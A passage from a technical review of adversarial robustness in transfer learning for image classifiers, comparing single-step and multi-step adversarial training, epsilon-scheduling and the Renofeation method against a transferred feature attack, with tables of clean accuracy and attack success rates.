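After the collapse, the training loss provides almost no pressure to undo it. Pan compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights from earlier in training, which was still robust. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the accuracy under PGD.

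SORA, by Teymourian and colleagues, is one of two remedies from 2026 that use information training already produces. It compares the gradient before the attack step with the gradient after it, and limits the step size to 0.02/(1 − v), where v is close to 1 when the two gradients agree. The limit is capped at 16 levels. The step can reach that cap when v is 0.9, but a v of 0.2 lowers the limit to 0.025, or about 6 levels. SORA then draws a random step size below the limit for each pixel value, so that the network cannot fit to a single step size.

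On PathMNIST, a medical dataset, SORA kept 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks. N-FGSM, an earlier single-step method that adds random noise, kept 1.9%. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet-100, where SORA kept 18.6% and N-FGSM kept 15.5%.

Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD drops by more than 8 points on a held-out set of images. Combined with a modified single-step loss, it reached 50.45% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The best multi-step result, which also used weight averaging, was 50.49%, and seven-step training can take about twice as long. However, the remedy is sensitive to its threshold. In one run, final accuracy was 50.61% with a threshold of 8 points, but 7.94% with a threshold of 10 points because the reset came one epoch too late.

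### Single-step fine-tuning from robust weights

Zhao and Bagchi found that plain FGSM needs no such safeguards when fine-tuning starts from a model that was itself adversarially trained. They used two transformers, Swin and ViT, adversarially pre-trained on ImageNet at a budget of 4 levels. They compared FGSM with seven-step PGD across five datasets and four ways of fine-tuning: training all the weights, only the linear layer, only the bias terms, or small extra layers called adapters.

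On the Swin transformer, robust accuracy (accuracy under a ten-step white-box PGD attack) was on average 0.39 percentage points lower with FGSM at a budget of 4 and 1.39 points lower at a budget of 8. Clean accuracy was 0.35 and 1.21 points higher with FGSM, and training took about a quarter of the time.

The next table gives results for the Swin transformer at a budget of 8 levels. Each pair of percentages is clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

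| Dataset | Weights trained | PGD | FGSM | Minutes, PGD and FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Dogs | all | 65.3% / 24.5% | 66.8% / 23.8% | 397 and 113 |
| Stanford Dogs | linear layer only | 88.0% / 34.2% | 89.1% / 33.4% | 352 and 69 |
| Oxford Flowers | all | 80.1% / 48.4% | 80.9% / 47.4% | 34 and 10 |
| Oxford Flowers | linear layer only | 80.7% / 41.6% | 80.5% / 40.4% | 30 and 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | all | 91.5% / 60.1% | 92.4% / 57.6% | 828 and 235 |
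| CIFAR-10 | linear layer only | 85.5% / 35.2% | 87.3% / 32.5% | 733 and 142 |

The choice of which weights to train matters far more than the choice of attack. On Stanford Dogs, whose pictures come from ImageNet, the robust features already suit the task, and training all the weights lowers both clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the features need to change, and training all the weights works much better.

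Part of the damage on Stanford Dogs seems to come from the randomly initialized linear layer, which sends large and mostly useless gradients into the extractor at the start of training. Robust linear initialization (RoLI) avoids this by adversarially training the linear layer first and then the whole network. At a perturbation budget of 4, it raised full fine-tuning's robust accuracy from about 40% to about 65%. Zhao and Bagchi got 64.56% in 182 minutes with FGSM in both stages, compared with 64.64% in 749 minutes with PGD in both.

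FGSM is probably steadier here because the robust weights start with a fairly smooth loss around each image, so a single large step and seven small ones lead to similar changes, at least for small budgets. Zhao and Bagchi also suggest that training fewer weights limits how far the features can move towards a collapsed solution. This fits their results, in which FGSM began to collapse at a budget of 12 levels when all the weights were trained, but stayed stable up to 32 when only the linear layer was trained. However, stability at that budget was of little practical use, since robust accuracy was only 5.0%, compared with 10.9% for PGD.

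Two features of the experiment favour FGSM. Zhao and Bagchi report the best robust accuracy during each run, which hides any decline near the end. They also contrast their fine-tuned transformers with a ResNet-50 that collapsed when trained from scratch, so some of the difference could come from the architecture. However, AutoAttack gave similar results on Stanford Dogs and Oxford Flowers, with average gaps between FGSM and PGD of at most 0.5 points, so a weak test is unlikely to explain the small gaps.

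### Starting from ordinary weights

Most public models have had no adversarial training. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues fine-tuned six such models on five datasets for 50 epochs, using a seven-step attack. On the Swin and ViT models, adversarial training with a budget of one level lowered clean accuracy by up to 14% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. At four levels the loss was at least 10%, and in the worst cases the classifier labelled fewer than 5% of clean images correctly.

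Ordinary fine-tuning learns the new task almost at once, but adversarial fine-tuning can start learning much later. With a fixed perturbation budget of 4 levels, clean accuracy on held-out images did not pass 5% until around epoch 10 on Caltech256, around epoch 25 on a dataset of car models, and after epoch 30 on one of aircraft types. Longer delays were associated with worse final classifiers, with a correlation above 0.9.

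The network's initial state explains the delay. At the start, even a small attack can change its features drastically, and the new linear layer has not yet learned which features go with which label. The easiest way to reduce the loss may then be to give nearly the same probabilities to every image. The loss curves on the car dataset are consistent with this. For about 20 epochs, the clean and adversarial losses were almost equal, as they would be for a classifier whose output did not depend on the image. Pre-training offers little benefit during that time.

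RoLI does not solve the problem. Adversarially training only the linear layer fails badly when the extractor is unstable, because a linear layer can only reweight the features it receives.

### Raising the budget gradually

The remedy of Ngnawé and colleagues, epsilon-scheduling, lets the network learn the task first. For a target budget ε, the budget at epoch t is

- 0 before epoch 12,
- ε × (t − 12)/25 from epoch 12 to epoch 37,
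- ε from epoch 37 to the end at epoch 50.

With a target of 8 levels, the budget at epoch 24 is 8 × 12/25, or 3.84 levels. Ngnawé and colleagues chose the two turning points from the hardest case in their first experiments, the Swin transformer on the aircraft dataset. In that case, the model took 11 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning to get close to its final accuracy, and the average delay under a fixed budget was about 37 epochs. The schedule can also save time if the developer skips the attack while the budget is zero. By the K + 1 rule, training then takes 79% of the computation needed with a fixed budget.

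The table shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at a budget of 4 levels, for the two datasets that Chin and colleagues also used. The robust figures come from a ten-step white-box attack. The CLIP models learned from captioned images, and the other four from labelled images.

| Pre-trained model | Birds, fixed | Birds, scheduled | Dogs, fixed | Dogs, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 49.2% / 19.4% | 70.1% / 19.6% | 57.1% / 19.8% | 69.1% / 15.9% |
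| ViT | 42.8% / 15.1% | 73.4% / 23.6% | 56.4% / 20.0% | 70.7% / 15.7% |
| Swin | 72.3% / 41.9% | 82.3% / 41.6% | 61.9% / 26.9% | 72.7% / 24.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 76.3% / 47.1% | 85.2% / 45.0% | 68.9% / 31.6% | 78.4% / 26.3% |
| CLIP ViT | 14.0% / 3.6% | 74.4% / 35.7% | 7.9% / 3.3% | 63.2% / 20.9% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | 28.9% / 14.3% | 79.1% / 42.1% | 23.9% / 11.3% | 70.9% / 25.9% |

Clean accuracy rose in every row. Robust accuracy rose sharply where the fixed budget had failed, as with the CLIP models, but often fell by a few points where it had worked. The largest gains came on the car dataset. At a budget of 8 levels, the CLIP ConvNeXt went from 1.3% clean and 1.1% robust accuracy to 90.0% and 55.2%. ResNet-50 gained much less on the aircraft dataset at the same budget, ending with 42.8% clean and 5.3% robust accuracy.

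Ngnawé and colleagues also average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target, which they call expected robustness. The schedule scored higher on this measure in all 60 comparisons (six models, five datasets and two budgets). For example, the Swin transformer's expected robustness on Stanford Dogs rose from 44.2% to 48.5%, even though its accuracy at the full budget fell from 26.9% to 24.3%. Expected robustness is a reasonable summary for disturbances of varying size. It is less suitable for a deliberate attacker, who has no reason to use less than the full budget unless someone might notice the change.

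The budget has to rise gradually. Jumping from zero to the full budget usually sent accuracy back to its starting level, where it stayed. A steady increase over all 50 epochs worked nearly as well as the three-part schedule. Drawing a random budget each epoch failed on the harder datasets because large budgets could come too early.

### How much robust pre-training still matters

Even with the schedule, ordinary weights give lower robust accuracy than robustly pre-trained ones. On the aircraft dataset at 4 levels, an ordinary Swin transformer with the schedule reached 73.8% clean and 32.0% robust accuracy, while a Swin transformer with robust pre-training and a fixed budget reached 74.0% and 56.5%. The schedule closed the gap in clean accuracy, but robust accuracy was still 24.5 points lower.

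*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a larger comparison, reports more favourable results for ordinary pre-training. It covers 40 pre-trained models and six datasets, with a ten-step attack and a budget of 4 levels during training. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best model overall was a ConvNeXt with ordinary pre-training on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, and the best model with robust pre-training came ninth. Models with robust pre-training took the top three places when training lasted only five epochs or changed only the linear layer.

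The winning ConvNeXt used a loss called TRADES, which may explain part of its success:

L = CE(f(x), y) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image x. The second measures how far the probabilities for the altered image x′ are from those for the clean one, and β sets its weight. If a two-class classifier gives 0.9 and 0.1 on the clean image but 0.5 and 0.5 on the altered one, the second term is 0.37β. The first term lets the network learn the task from clean images from the start, which standard adversarial training with a fixed budget does not allow. The study also tuned the learning rate separately for each combination of model and dataset, which could also help with difficult starting weights.

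Its ranking combines accuracy on clean images, on images with common faults such as blur and noise, and under three kinds of adversarial attack. Two of these five parts involve no attacker and may favour ordinary pre-training, so the ranking does not rule out that robust weights are better against an attacker who uses the full ℓ∞ budget.

Theory gives some support to robust pre-training in a much simpler setting. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that a simplified transformer with adversarial pre-training can adapt to new classification tasks and remain robust without further adversarial training. The same transformer with ordinary pre-training cannot reach the best possible robustness, however many tasks it is pre-trained on. Both versions adapt only through the examples in their input, with their weights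 fixed, so the proof does not show that fine-tuning from ordinary weights has the same limit.

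## Matching features from random weights

Unlike adversarial fine-tuning, Renofeation, the method of Chin and colleagues, discards the pre-trained weights and uses the pre-trained model only as a guide during training. The case for it rests on three premises:

1. The attack works because the transferred classifier resembles the pre-trained model.
2. The resemblance comes from inherited weights and from matched features.
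3. Most of the accuracy gained from the pre-trained model survives if training transfers only its features, and only loosely.

If all three hold, a network that starts from random weights and loosely matches the public features should be nearly as accurate as DELTA and nearly as hard to attack as a re-trained classifier.

### Resemblance and attack success

Chin and colleagues measured how far 25 classifiers were from the pre-trained model, one for each combination of their five baseline methods and five datasets. They measured both the squared distance between the weights and the distance between the features on the training images. By both measures, classifiers farther from the pre-trained model tended to have a lower ASR. Even with plain fine-tuning, the ASR ranged from 14.07% on Oxford Flowers to 89.36% on Stanford Dogs. They attribute such differences to how far each classifier ends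 up from the pre-trained model.

This is only a correlation. Five of the 25 are re-trained classifiers, which are far away and hard to attack, and they could account for much of the correlation. The datasets also differ in the number of classes and in how confidently a classifier can separate them, which affects how easily a small perturbation changes the predicted label.

Broader comparisons of networks give the premise mixed support. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) compared many public convolutional networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures how closely two networks agree on which images in a shared set have similar features, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (full agreement). A decision-tree model predicted the success of some transferred attacks with over 90% accuracy, but the results varied between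 subsets of the data. The DenseNet networks were unusually dissimilar to the others, yet complex networks were more vulnerable to some of the transferred attacks. All the scores lay between 0.32 and 0.57, however, so the study provides little evidence about a fine-tuned copy that is much closer to its original.

An attack can also carry over between networks that share no weights. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, varying only the random seed. Pixel changes that fooled some of these networks worked almost as well on the others, though the perturbation budgets were large.

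All ten had learned the same classes from the same images. A re-trained dog classifier, however, has different labels and training images from the public model. The attacker in Chin and colleagues' experiments tries to raise the activation of one neuron in the public model, and that neuron may have no counterpart in the re-trained network. The low ASR of re-training probably depends on these differences as well as on the random initial weights.

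### Removing the inherited weights

Fine-tuning leaves most weights close to their original values. In *ReMoS*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) divided each weight of a fine-tuned classifier by its original value and found that most of the ratios were around 1. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) measured the distance between whole sets of weights. On one collection of ordinary photographs, a fine-tuned network was 165 units from the pre-trained model, while a network trained from random weights was 797 units away. Part of that gap exists before training begins, because random weights are already far from the pre-trained ones.

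Neyshabur and colleagues' comparison of features is more informative. They trained ResNet-50 networks on chest X-rays and used CKA to compare a fine-tuned network with the pre-trained model and with a network trained from random weights.

| Part of the network | Fine-tuned and pre-trained | Fine-tuned and random start |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.6225 | 0.0036 |
| Stage 1 | 0.4592 | 0.0011 |
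| Stage 2 | 0.2896 | 0.0022 |
| Stage 3 | 0.1877 | 0.0003 |
| Stage 4 | 0.0453 | 0.0808 |

In the early layers, the starting weights largely determine the features. By stage 4, the fine-tuned network was no more similar to the pre-trained model than to the network that started from random weights. The attack works on the output of this last stage, so inherited weights may matter less for images that differ from ImageNet's as much as X-rays do. None of Chin and colleagues' five datasets differs from ImageNet that much.

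DELTA-R tests the effect of inherited weights directly by using the same matching penalty as DELTA but starting from random weights. On ResNet-18, this change lowered the mean ASR from 74.3% to 31.8%, while mean clean accuracy fell only from 83.0% to 81.7%. Re-training without the penalty reached 67.9% clean accuracy, so DELTA-R kept about 92% of DELTA's accuracy advantage over re-training.

This is a surprising amount to recover from between 2,040 and 12,000 images. The likely reason is how much the penalty adds to each image. A label only identifies one class out of 40 to 200. In a ResNet-18 with the usual input size, the outputs of the four stages have these sizes:

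| Stage | Channels × height × width | Values to match per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 × 56 × 56 | 200,704 |
| 2 | 128 × 28 × 28 | 100,352 |
| 3 | 256 × 14 × 14 | 50,176 |
| 4 | 512 × 7 × 7 | 25,088 |

Each training image therefore comes with 376,320 numbers describing how the public model responds to it, and those responses reflect what the model learned from 1.2 million other images.

Pre-trained weights also help in ways unrelated to recognising objects. Neyshabur and colleagues cut images into blocks and shuffled the blocks. The smallest blocks were single pixels, and shuffling these destroys every shape a network could recognise. Networks with pre-trained weights still learned faster than networks with random ones. Matching features from random weights does not provide this benefit, which may be one reason why DELTA-R trains for 90,000 updates and fine-tuning for 30,000.

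### What the matched features pass on

DELTA-R's mean ASR is 31.8%, still almost six times that of re-training, and its ASR on Stanford 40 Actions is 60.83%. Both methods start from random weights, so the matching penalty must bring back part of the vulnerability.

It is less obvious how, because the penalty compares the two networks only on unaltered training images, while the attack depends on how they respond to altered ones. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) studied the same puzzle on ImageNet in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, training ResNet-18 networks to imitate a ResNet-50 with three methods that copied either its features or its output probabilities. Of the adversarial images that fooled the ResNet-50, 44.2% also fooled an independently trained ResNet-18, and 48% to 52% fooled the networks trained to imitate the ResNet-50.

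To test whether imitation had made the network more fragile in general, Ojha and colleagues attacked it with images crafted on an unrelated network. The imitating network did about as well as the independent network, so its extra vulnerability was specific to attacks crafted on the network it had copied.

Ojha and colleagues' experiment on colour is a clearer example of how training on ordinary images can pass on a network's responses to altered ones. They trained a ResNet-50 on recoloured photographs until it gave the same label before and after recolouring for 92.5% of images. An independently trained ResNet-18 did so for 71.3%. Another ResNet-18, trained to copy the ResNet-50's output probabilities without any recolouring, did so for 82.1%. They suggest that these probabilities indicate how far each image lies from the boundaries between classes. A network that reproduces those distances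 for many images will also reproduce much of the boundaries.

The rise of 4 to 8 points in their attack is much smaller than the 26-point gap between DELTA-R and re-training. Their independent network had learned the same task as the ResNet-50, so it already shared many of its weaknesses. DELTA-R also matches the features that the attacker manipulates, because each of the 512 values in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 is the average of one 7 × 7 channel in stage 4. When Ojha and colleagues matched one layer at a time, matching deeper layers transferred more of the behaviour.

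In one setting, matching did not make the network more vulnerable to transferred attacks. When a ResNet-18 imitated a vision transformer, adversarial images crafted on the transformer fooled the ResNet-18 no more often than they fooled an independent network. Convolutional networks seem to have difficulty copying transformers' internal behaviour, which could also limit how much accuracy they gain from matching one.

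Errors can also pass from one network to another outside image classification. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a small language model trained on text in which "tha" replaced every "the". A second model trained to imitate it picked up the mistake.

### The Renofeation procedure

Renofeation keeps the matching penalty but prevents the new network from fitting the public features too closely. The full procedure is as follows:

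1. Build a network with the same design as the pre-trained model, and give all its layers random weights, including the new linear layer. Keep the pre-trained model alongside it, with its weights fixed.
2. Feed a batch of 64 training images through both networks.
3. Compute the cross-entropy from the new network's predictions, and add the penalty for differences between the two networks' features at the end of each stage.
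4. During this pass, set a random 10% of the new network's channels to zero after each matched layer. This is spatial dropout.
5. Update the new network's weights, and repeat from step 2 until it has made 90,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.01.
6. Continue for 30,000 updates at a constant learning rate of 0.005, saving a copy of the weights every 500 updates.
7. Average the 60 copies. This is stochastic weight averaging (SWA), and the result is the final classifier.

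The developer then no longer needs the pre-trained model, and dropout is off when the classifier is in use.

Without steps 4, 6 and 7, the procedure is DELTA-R. Over 90,000 updates of 64 images each, the network trains on each picture in Stanford Dogs about 480 times and each picture in Oxford Flowers about 2,800 times. It therefore has many chances to reproduce the public features of these pictures in detail, including details that don't improve accuracy on new pictures.

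Dropout makes an exact match impossible. Suppose that a value in the public model is t and the corresponding value in the new network is a. In one update out of ten, dropout replaces a with zero. In the other nine, standard software scales it up to a/0.9, which keeps its average at a. If the penalty compares the features after dropout, its average is

0.1 × t² + 0.9 × (a/0.9 − t)² = (a − t)² + a²/9

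Even when a equals t, the penalty is t²/9. Its minimum is t²/10, when a is 0.9t. Dropping a channel also changes the input to every later stage, so the network cannot rely on any single channel to reproduce the features in those stages.

Weight averaging also loosens the match. With a constant learning rate, the weights keep moving because each batch pulls them in a slightly different direction. The average of many copies lies nearer the middle of the region they move through. It usually fits the training images less closely than conventionally trained weights do, but does better on new ones. *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018), which introduced stochastic weight averaging (SWA), reports this improvement with almost no extra computation.

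Label smoothing also discourages overfitting, by setting the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1. Chin and colleagues say that it raises the cross-entropy on the training images but hardly changes how well the features match.

### Adding dropout and weight averaging

Chin and colleagues tested each addition alone and then both together on ResNet-18. Each cell below gives clean accuracy (%), ASR (%), and feature loss, which measures the distance from the public features. The last row gives the mean of each column.

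| Dataset | DELTA-R | DELTA-R with dropout | DELTA-R with averaging | Renofeation (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 82.49 / 37.93 / 0.70 | 81.21 / 17.91 / 0.86 | 80.32 / 12.87 / 0.86 | 78.11 / 9.83 / 1.00 |
| Birds | 77.58 / 7.28 / 1.48 | 77.72 / 4.24 / 1.57 | 78.92 / 3.65 / 1.63 | 79.03 / 3.41 / 1.68 |
| Actions | 76.79 / 60.83 / 0.72 | 78.00 / 18.98 / 1.03 | 78.07 / 23.62 / 0.87 | 79.07 / 7.16 / 1.06 |
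| Indoor | 77.39 / 38.48 / 0.68 | 77.31 / 22.30 / 0.89 | 77.69 / 16.72 / 0.82 | 76.79 / 11.08 / 1.02 |
| Flowers | 94.49 / 14.30 / 0.56 | 95.35 / 7.44 / 0.68 | 94.81 / 2.95 / 0.73 | 95.59 / 2.86 / 0.81 |
| Mean | 81.75 / 31.76 / 0.83 | 81.92 / 14.17 / 1.01 | 81.96 / 11.96 / 0.98 | 81.72 / 6.87 / 1.11 |

Either addition alone more than halves the mean ASR, and both together bring it to 6.87%, close to the 5.54% of re-training. Mean accuracy stays almost constant. It matches the 81.56% average of plain fine-tuning and is 1.3 points below DELTA.

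The method did best on Actions, where both additions together lowered the ASR from 60.83% to 7.16% and raised clean accuracy by 2.28 points, to above DELTA's 77.69%. The detailed match evidently included much that helped the attacker but not the classifier.

The random start remains essential. When Chin and colleagues added dropout to ordinary DELTA, its ASR fell somewhat, and weight averaging made little difference. With either change, DELTA remained highly vulnerable on Dogs, Actions and Indoor. Work by Neyshabur and colleagues suggests why averaging does so little for DELTA. They found that the loss did not rise along a straight line between the weights of two fine-tuned networks, but rose clearly between those of networks trained from random weights. Fine-tuned networks apparently stay in one low-loss region, so averaging them gives another network in that region, near the weights that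 the attacker has.

Dropout and averaging can't replace the matching penalty either. They improved the clean accuracy of re-training, but it was still lower than DELTA's on every dataset except Birds.

### Changing the strength of the match

A simpler way to loosen the match would be to reduce λ, the weight of the matching penalty in the total loss. Chin and colleagues trained DELTA-R with λ set to 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10 on each dataset. Lower values generally reduced the ASR, but also reduced clean accuracy. Tuning λ therefore lets a developer choose a balance between robustness and clean accuracy, but doesn't achieve what dropout and averaging do.

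A single feature with a simple loss shows where the trade-off comes from. Suppose that the labels alone would lead training to a value of 1 and that the public model's value is 3. Training minimises

(f − 1)² + λ(f − 3)²

and the best value is f = (1 + 3λ)/(1 + λ). With λ at 10, f is 2.82, very near the public value. With λ at 1 it is 2, and with λ at 0.1 it is 1.18. As f moves away from what the attacker knows, it moves towards what the network would have learned from the scarce labels alone. At λ = 0, the method is re-training.

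Lowering λ also weakens the match for every feature and image, including the parts of the match that help the network generalise. Dropout and averaging mostly stop the network from fitting the last details of the training images, which matter less for new images.

A more selective penalty might also remove some of the vulnerability. Chin and colleagues' version of DELTA omits the attention weights that Li and colleagues gave to each filter, so a flower classifier has to reproduce even responses that the public model uses to recognise trucks or dogs. Chin and colleagues did not test whether restoring the weights would help.

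### What feature distance leaves out

Within each dataset, the variant with the highest feature loss has the lowest ASR, and the variant with the lowest feature loss has the highest ASR. The variants in between do not always follow this pattern. On Indoor, weight averaging leaves the features closer to the public model's than dropout does (a feature loss of 0.82 against 0.89), yet its ASR is lower (16.72% against 22.30%). On Dogs, both have a feature loss of 0.86, but the ASR is 12.87% with weight averaging and 17.91% with dropout.

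The attack succeeded on about 231 of the 1,036 images that the dropout classifier had labelled correctly, and on about 174 of the 1,041 that the averaged classifier had labelled correctly. The difference is roughly three times its sampling error, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain it, even though the Indoor test set has only 1,340 images. Chin and colleagues give one result for each setting, so differences between training runs might explain it.

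Feature loss is also a poor guide to attack success across datasets. DELTA-R's feature loss is smallest on Flowers, at 0.56, where the ASR is 14.30%. On Actions, its feature loss is 0.72, and the attack succeeds more than four times as often.

There are good mathematical reasons why distance and vulnerability can come apart. Gupta and colleagues consider a network that computes a score w · φ(x) from features φ(x), and a second network whose features are Q⁻¹φ(x) and whose linear weights are Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The score of the second network is

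(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

For any image, altered or not, both networks therefore give the same score, so an altered image that fools one also fools the other. Yet their features can be far apart. In the simplest case, Q only reorders the features.

A network trained with the matching penalty is unlikely to reorder its features, but it may well shrink them. In the dropout calculation above, the best response to the penalty was to make each value 10% smaller. Shrinking all the penultimate features by 10% raises the feature loss, but if the linear layer's weights grow by 11% to compensate, the network gives the same scores as before and is just as vulnerable.

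Whether the attack succeeds depends on more specific quantities. If the attacker changes the image by δ, the private features change by approximately J(x)δ, where J(x) is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the pixels. The label changes from class c to class k when

(w_k − w_c) · J(x)δ > m

where m is the correct class's lead over class k. The feature loss measures none of the terms in this inequality. A classifier can resist the attack because it responds less to small changes in general, or because it has a larger lead, even if it resembles the public model closely. Weight averaging could plausibly have either effect.

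Some of Renofeation's results fit this explanation better than they fit similarity alone. On Birds its ASR is 3.41%, compared with 6.14% for re-training, even though the re-trained network was trained without the public features. Re-trained classifiers label fewer bird images correctly, and their correct answers may have narrower margins, so even a change unrelated to their features could reverse some of those answers. A control like that of Ojha and colleagues, with images crafted on an unrelated network, would show how much of the improvement comes from differing from the public model and how much from greater robustness in general.

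Researchers still use dissimilarity as a defence, for language models as well as images. *AnchorRep* (2026) pushes language models' internal representations apart and compares pairs drawn from 20 models using four measures of similarity. One measures how similarly two models rank pairs of prompts, and another how well they separate harmful prompts from benign ones. These measures capture different things, so a low score on one doesn't guarantee a low score on the others.

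### Stanford Dogs

Renofeation labels 78.11% of clean dog pictures correctly, compared with 84.39% for DELTA, a difference of 6.28 points. On the other four datasets, the two methods differ by less than 0.1 points on average.

Chin and colleagues suspect that the overlap between Stanford Dogs and ImageNet explains the loss. A linear classifier on the unchanged public extractor already reaches 84.22%, almost the same as DELTA. The pre-trained weights evidently contain most of what a dog classifier needs, and a new network can recover only part of that by matching features on 12,000 pictures. Each way of loosening the match also lowers accuracy on this dataset, from 82.49% for DELTA-R to 81.21% with dropout, 80.32% with averaging and 78.11% with both.

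The trade-off, largely absent on the other datasets, therefore returns when the new task is already part of the old one. Under attack, Renofeation still labels about 70% of all the dog test images correctly, compared with 67% for re-training and under 4% for DELTA.

### Smaller training sets

The matching penalty uses only the developer's own images, so a smaller dataset gives the new network less information about the public model. Chin and colleagues repeated the ResNet-18 experiment with 66% and 33% of the training images in each class. At 33%, the network trains on six or seven pictures of each flower and about ten of each bird. The table gives mean clean accuracy and mean ASR across the five datasets.

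| Share of training images | DELTA | Renofeation | Re-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83.0% / 74.3% | 81.7% / 6.9% | 67.9% / 5.5% |
| 66% | 80.3% / 78.2% | 79.2% / 7.6% | 58.9% / 7.0% |
| 33% | 75.4% / 79.2% | 72.7% / 9.3% | 39.2% / 9.0% |

The accuracy gap between DELTA and Renofeation was 1.3 points with all the data, 1.2 points with 66% and 2.7 points with 33%. On Indoor, however, the gap shrank from 1.57 points with all the images to 0.75 with a third of them. On Birds and Actions, Renofeation was more accurate than DELTA with all the data and with 66%, but about 1.5 points less accurate with 33%. Dogs had the largest gap at all three data sizes, and it was 7.67 points with 33%.

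Chin and colleagues conclude that Renofeation is even more preferable when data are limited, because its lead over re-training grows from about 14 points to about 34. However, its clean accuracy also falls somewhat further below DELTA's. The security benefit barely changes, since with a third of the images Renofeation's mean ASR is still about 70 points lower than DELTA's.

### Other networks

Chin and colleagues also tested two deeper networks (ResNet-50 and ResNet-101) and MobileNetV2, a compact network for devices with little computing power. The table again gives mean clean accuracy and mean ASR.

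| Network | DELTA | Renofeation | Re-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.0% / 74.3% | 81.7% / 6.9% | 67.9% / 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 86.1% / 65.7% | 84.9% / 4.4% | 68.3% / 5.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 86.6% / 70.3% | 85.4% / 4.9% | 68.9% / 5.5% |
| MobileNetV2 | 83.0% / 50.7% | 80.5% / 6.9% | 68.1% / 7.2% |

Renofeation benefits from larger networks about as much as DELTA does, while re-training gains very little from them. Renofeation's ASR is slightly below re-training's on all three additional networks. It lowers accuracy by about 1.2 points on the deeper ResNets and 2.5 on MobileNetV2. On Dogs, the drop is larger for every additional network than for ResNet-18, reaching 8.04 points on ResNet-101 and 8.44 on MobileNetV2.

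The comparison may slightly favour Renofeation, because Chin and colleagues tuned DELTA's training settings on ResNet-18 and reused them for the other networks. The results for deeper networks may also depend on long training. Zhang and colleagues trained every method for 30,000 updates and found Renofeation less accurate on ResNet-50 than on ResNet-18.

All four networks are convolutional, so these experiments do not show how well the method would work with transformers, which many developers now fine-tune. Chin and colleagues also did not include adversarial training in the data-size or architecture tests. Their results show that Renofeation keeps its advantage over DELTA and re-training as the dataset shrinks or the network changes, but not whether it keeps its advantage over adversarial training.

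## The direct comparison of accuracy, attack success and cost

Chin and colleagues compared adversarial training with Renofeation in one experiment. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers in four ways on the same five datasets, then attacked them all with photographs altered to increase the activation of a single neuron in the public model. All four methods use the feature-matching penalty, so the experiment compares two ways of reducing DELTA's vulnerability. One keeps the pre-trained weights and adds adversarial training, and the other starts again from random weights.

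### Four methods and their means

Ordinary DELTA is the baseline. Plain adversarial training is DELTA with PGD-3, which makes each altered training image in three PGD steps. Regularised adversarial training adds Renofeation's dropout and weight averaging to plain adversarial training. Renofeation itself uses both, but it starts from random weights and never trains on altered images. The table gives means over the five datasets.

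| Method | Extractor starts from | Clean accuracy | ASR | Correct if every image is attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DELTA | pre-trained weights | 83.0% | 74.3% | 21% |
| Plain adversarial training | pre-trained weights | 81.7% | 54.7% | 37% |
| Regularised adversarial training | pre-trained weights | 83.2% | 33.4% | 55% |
| Renofeation | random weights | 81.7% | 6.9% | 76% |

The last column is mean clean accuracy multiplied by (1 − mean ASR), which can differ slightly from the average of the five separate products. For Renofeation, the two calculations give 76.1% and 76.3%.

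On these figures, Renofeation is clearly a better choice than plain adversarial training, because it has the same clean accuracy and a much lower attack success rate. Each classifier labels about 817 of 1,000 clean test images correctly. When the attacker alters those 817 images, the adversarially trained classifier gets about 447 wrong and the Renofeation classifier about 56.

Regularised adversarial training is a stronger alternative to Renofeation. Its average clean accuracy is the highest of the four methods, 1.5 points above Renofeation's and slightly above DELTA's, and its ASR is less than half of DELTA's. Its ASR is still high, though, since the attack turns one in three correct answers into wrong ones.

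Comparing plain adversarial training with Renofeation exaggerates the benefit of the random start, because only Renofeation has dropout and averaging. DELTA-R, whose only defence is the random start, had a mean ASR of 31.8% at the same clean accuracy as plain adversarial training. The random start therefore lowers the ASR by about 23 points when neither method uses dropout and averaging, and by about 27 points when both do. Against this attacker, DELTA-R does about as well as regularised adversarial training.

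Dropout and averaging helped adversarial training far more than they helped ordinary DELTA, which stayed highly vulnerable on three datasets with either one. Overfitting may be the reason. With batches of 64, a run of 60,000 updates would use each picture in Oxford Flowers almost 1,900 times. A network can learn to resist changes to those pictures without resisting changes to new ones, and dropout and averaging both make it harder to fit the training pictures so closely. Pan's work on single-step training also found that a running average of the weights was more robust than the latest weights, though in that case the latest weights had collapsed.

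### How often the attacker has to appear

A developer has to choose between 1.5 points of clean accuracy and 27 points of ASR. Suppose that an attacker has altered a share q of the images a classifier receives. If the classifier has clean accuracy A and attack success rate s, its expected accuracy is

A × (1 − q × s)

If the classifier gets an image wrong before the attack, the formula also counts it as wrong afterwards. The alteration could occasionally correct a mistake, but the attacker isn't trying to.

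| Share of images attacked | DELTA | Plain adversarial training | Regularised adversarial training | Renofeation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.0% | 81.7% | 83.2% | 81.7% |
| 1% | 82.4% | 81.3% | 82.9% | 81.6% |
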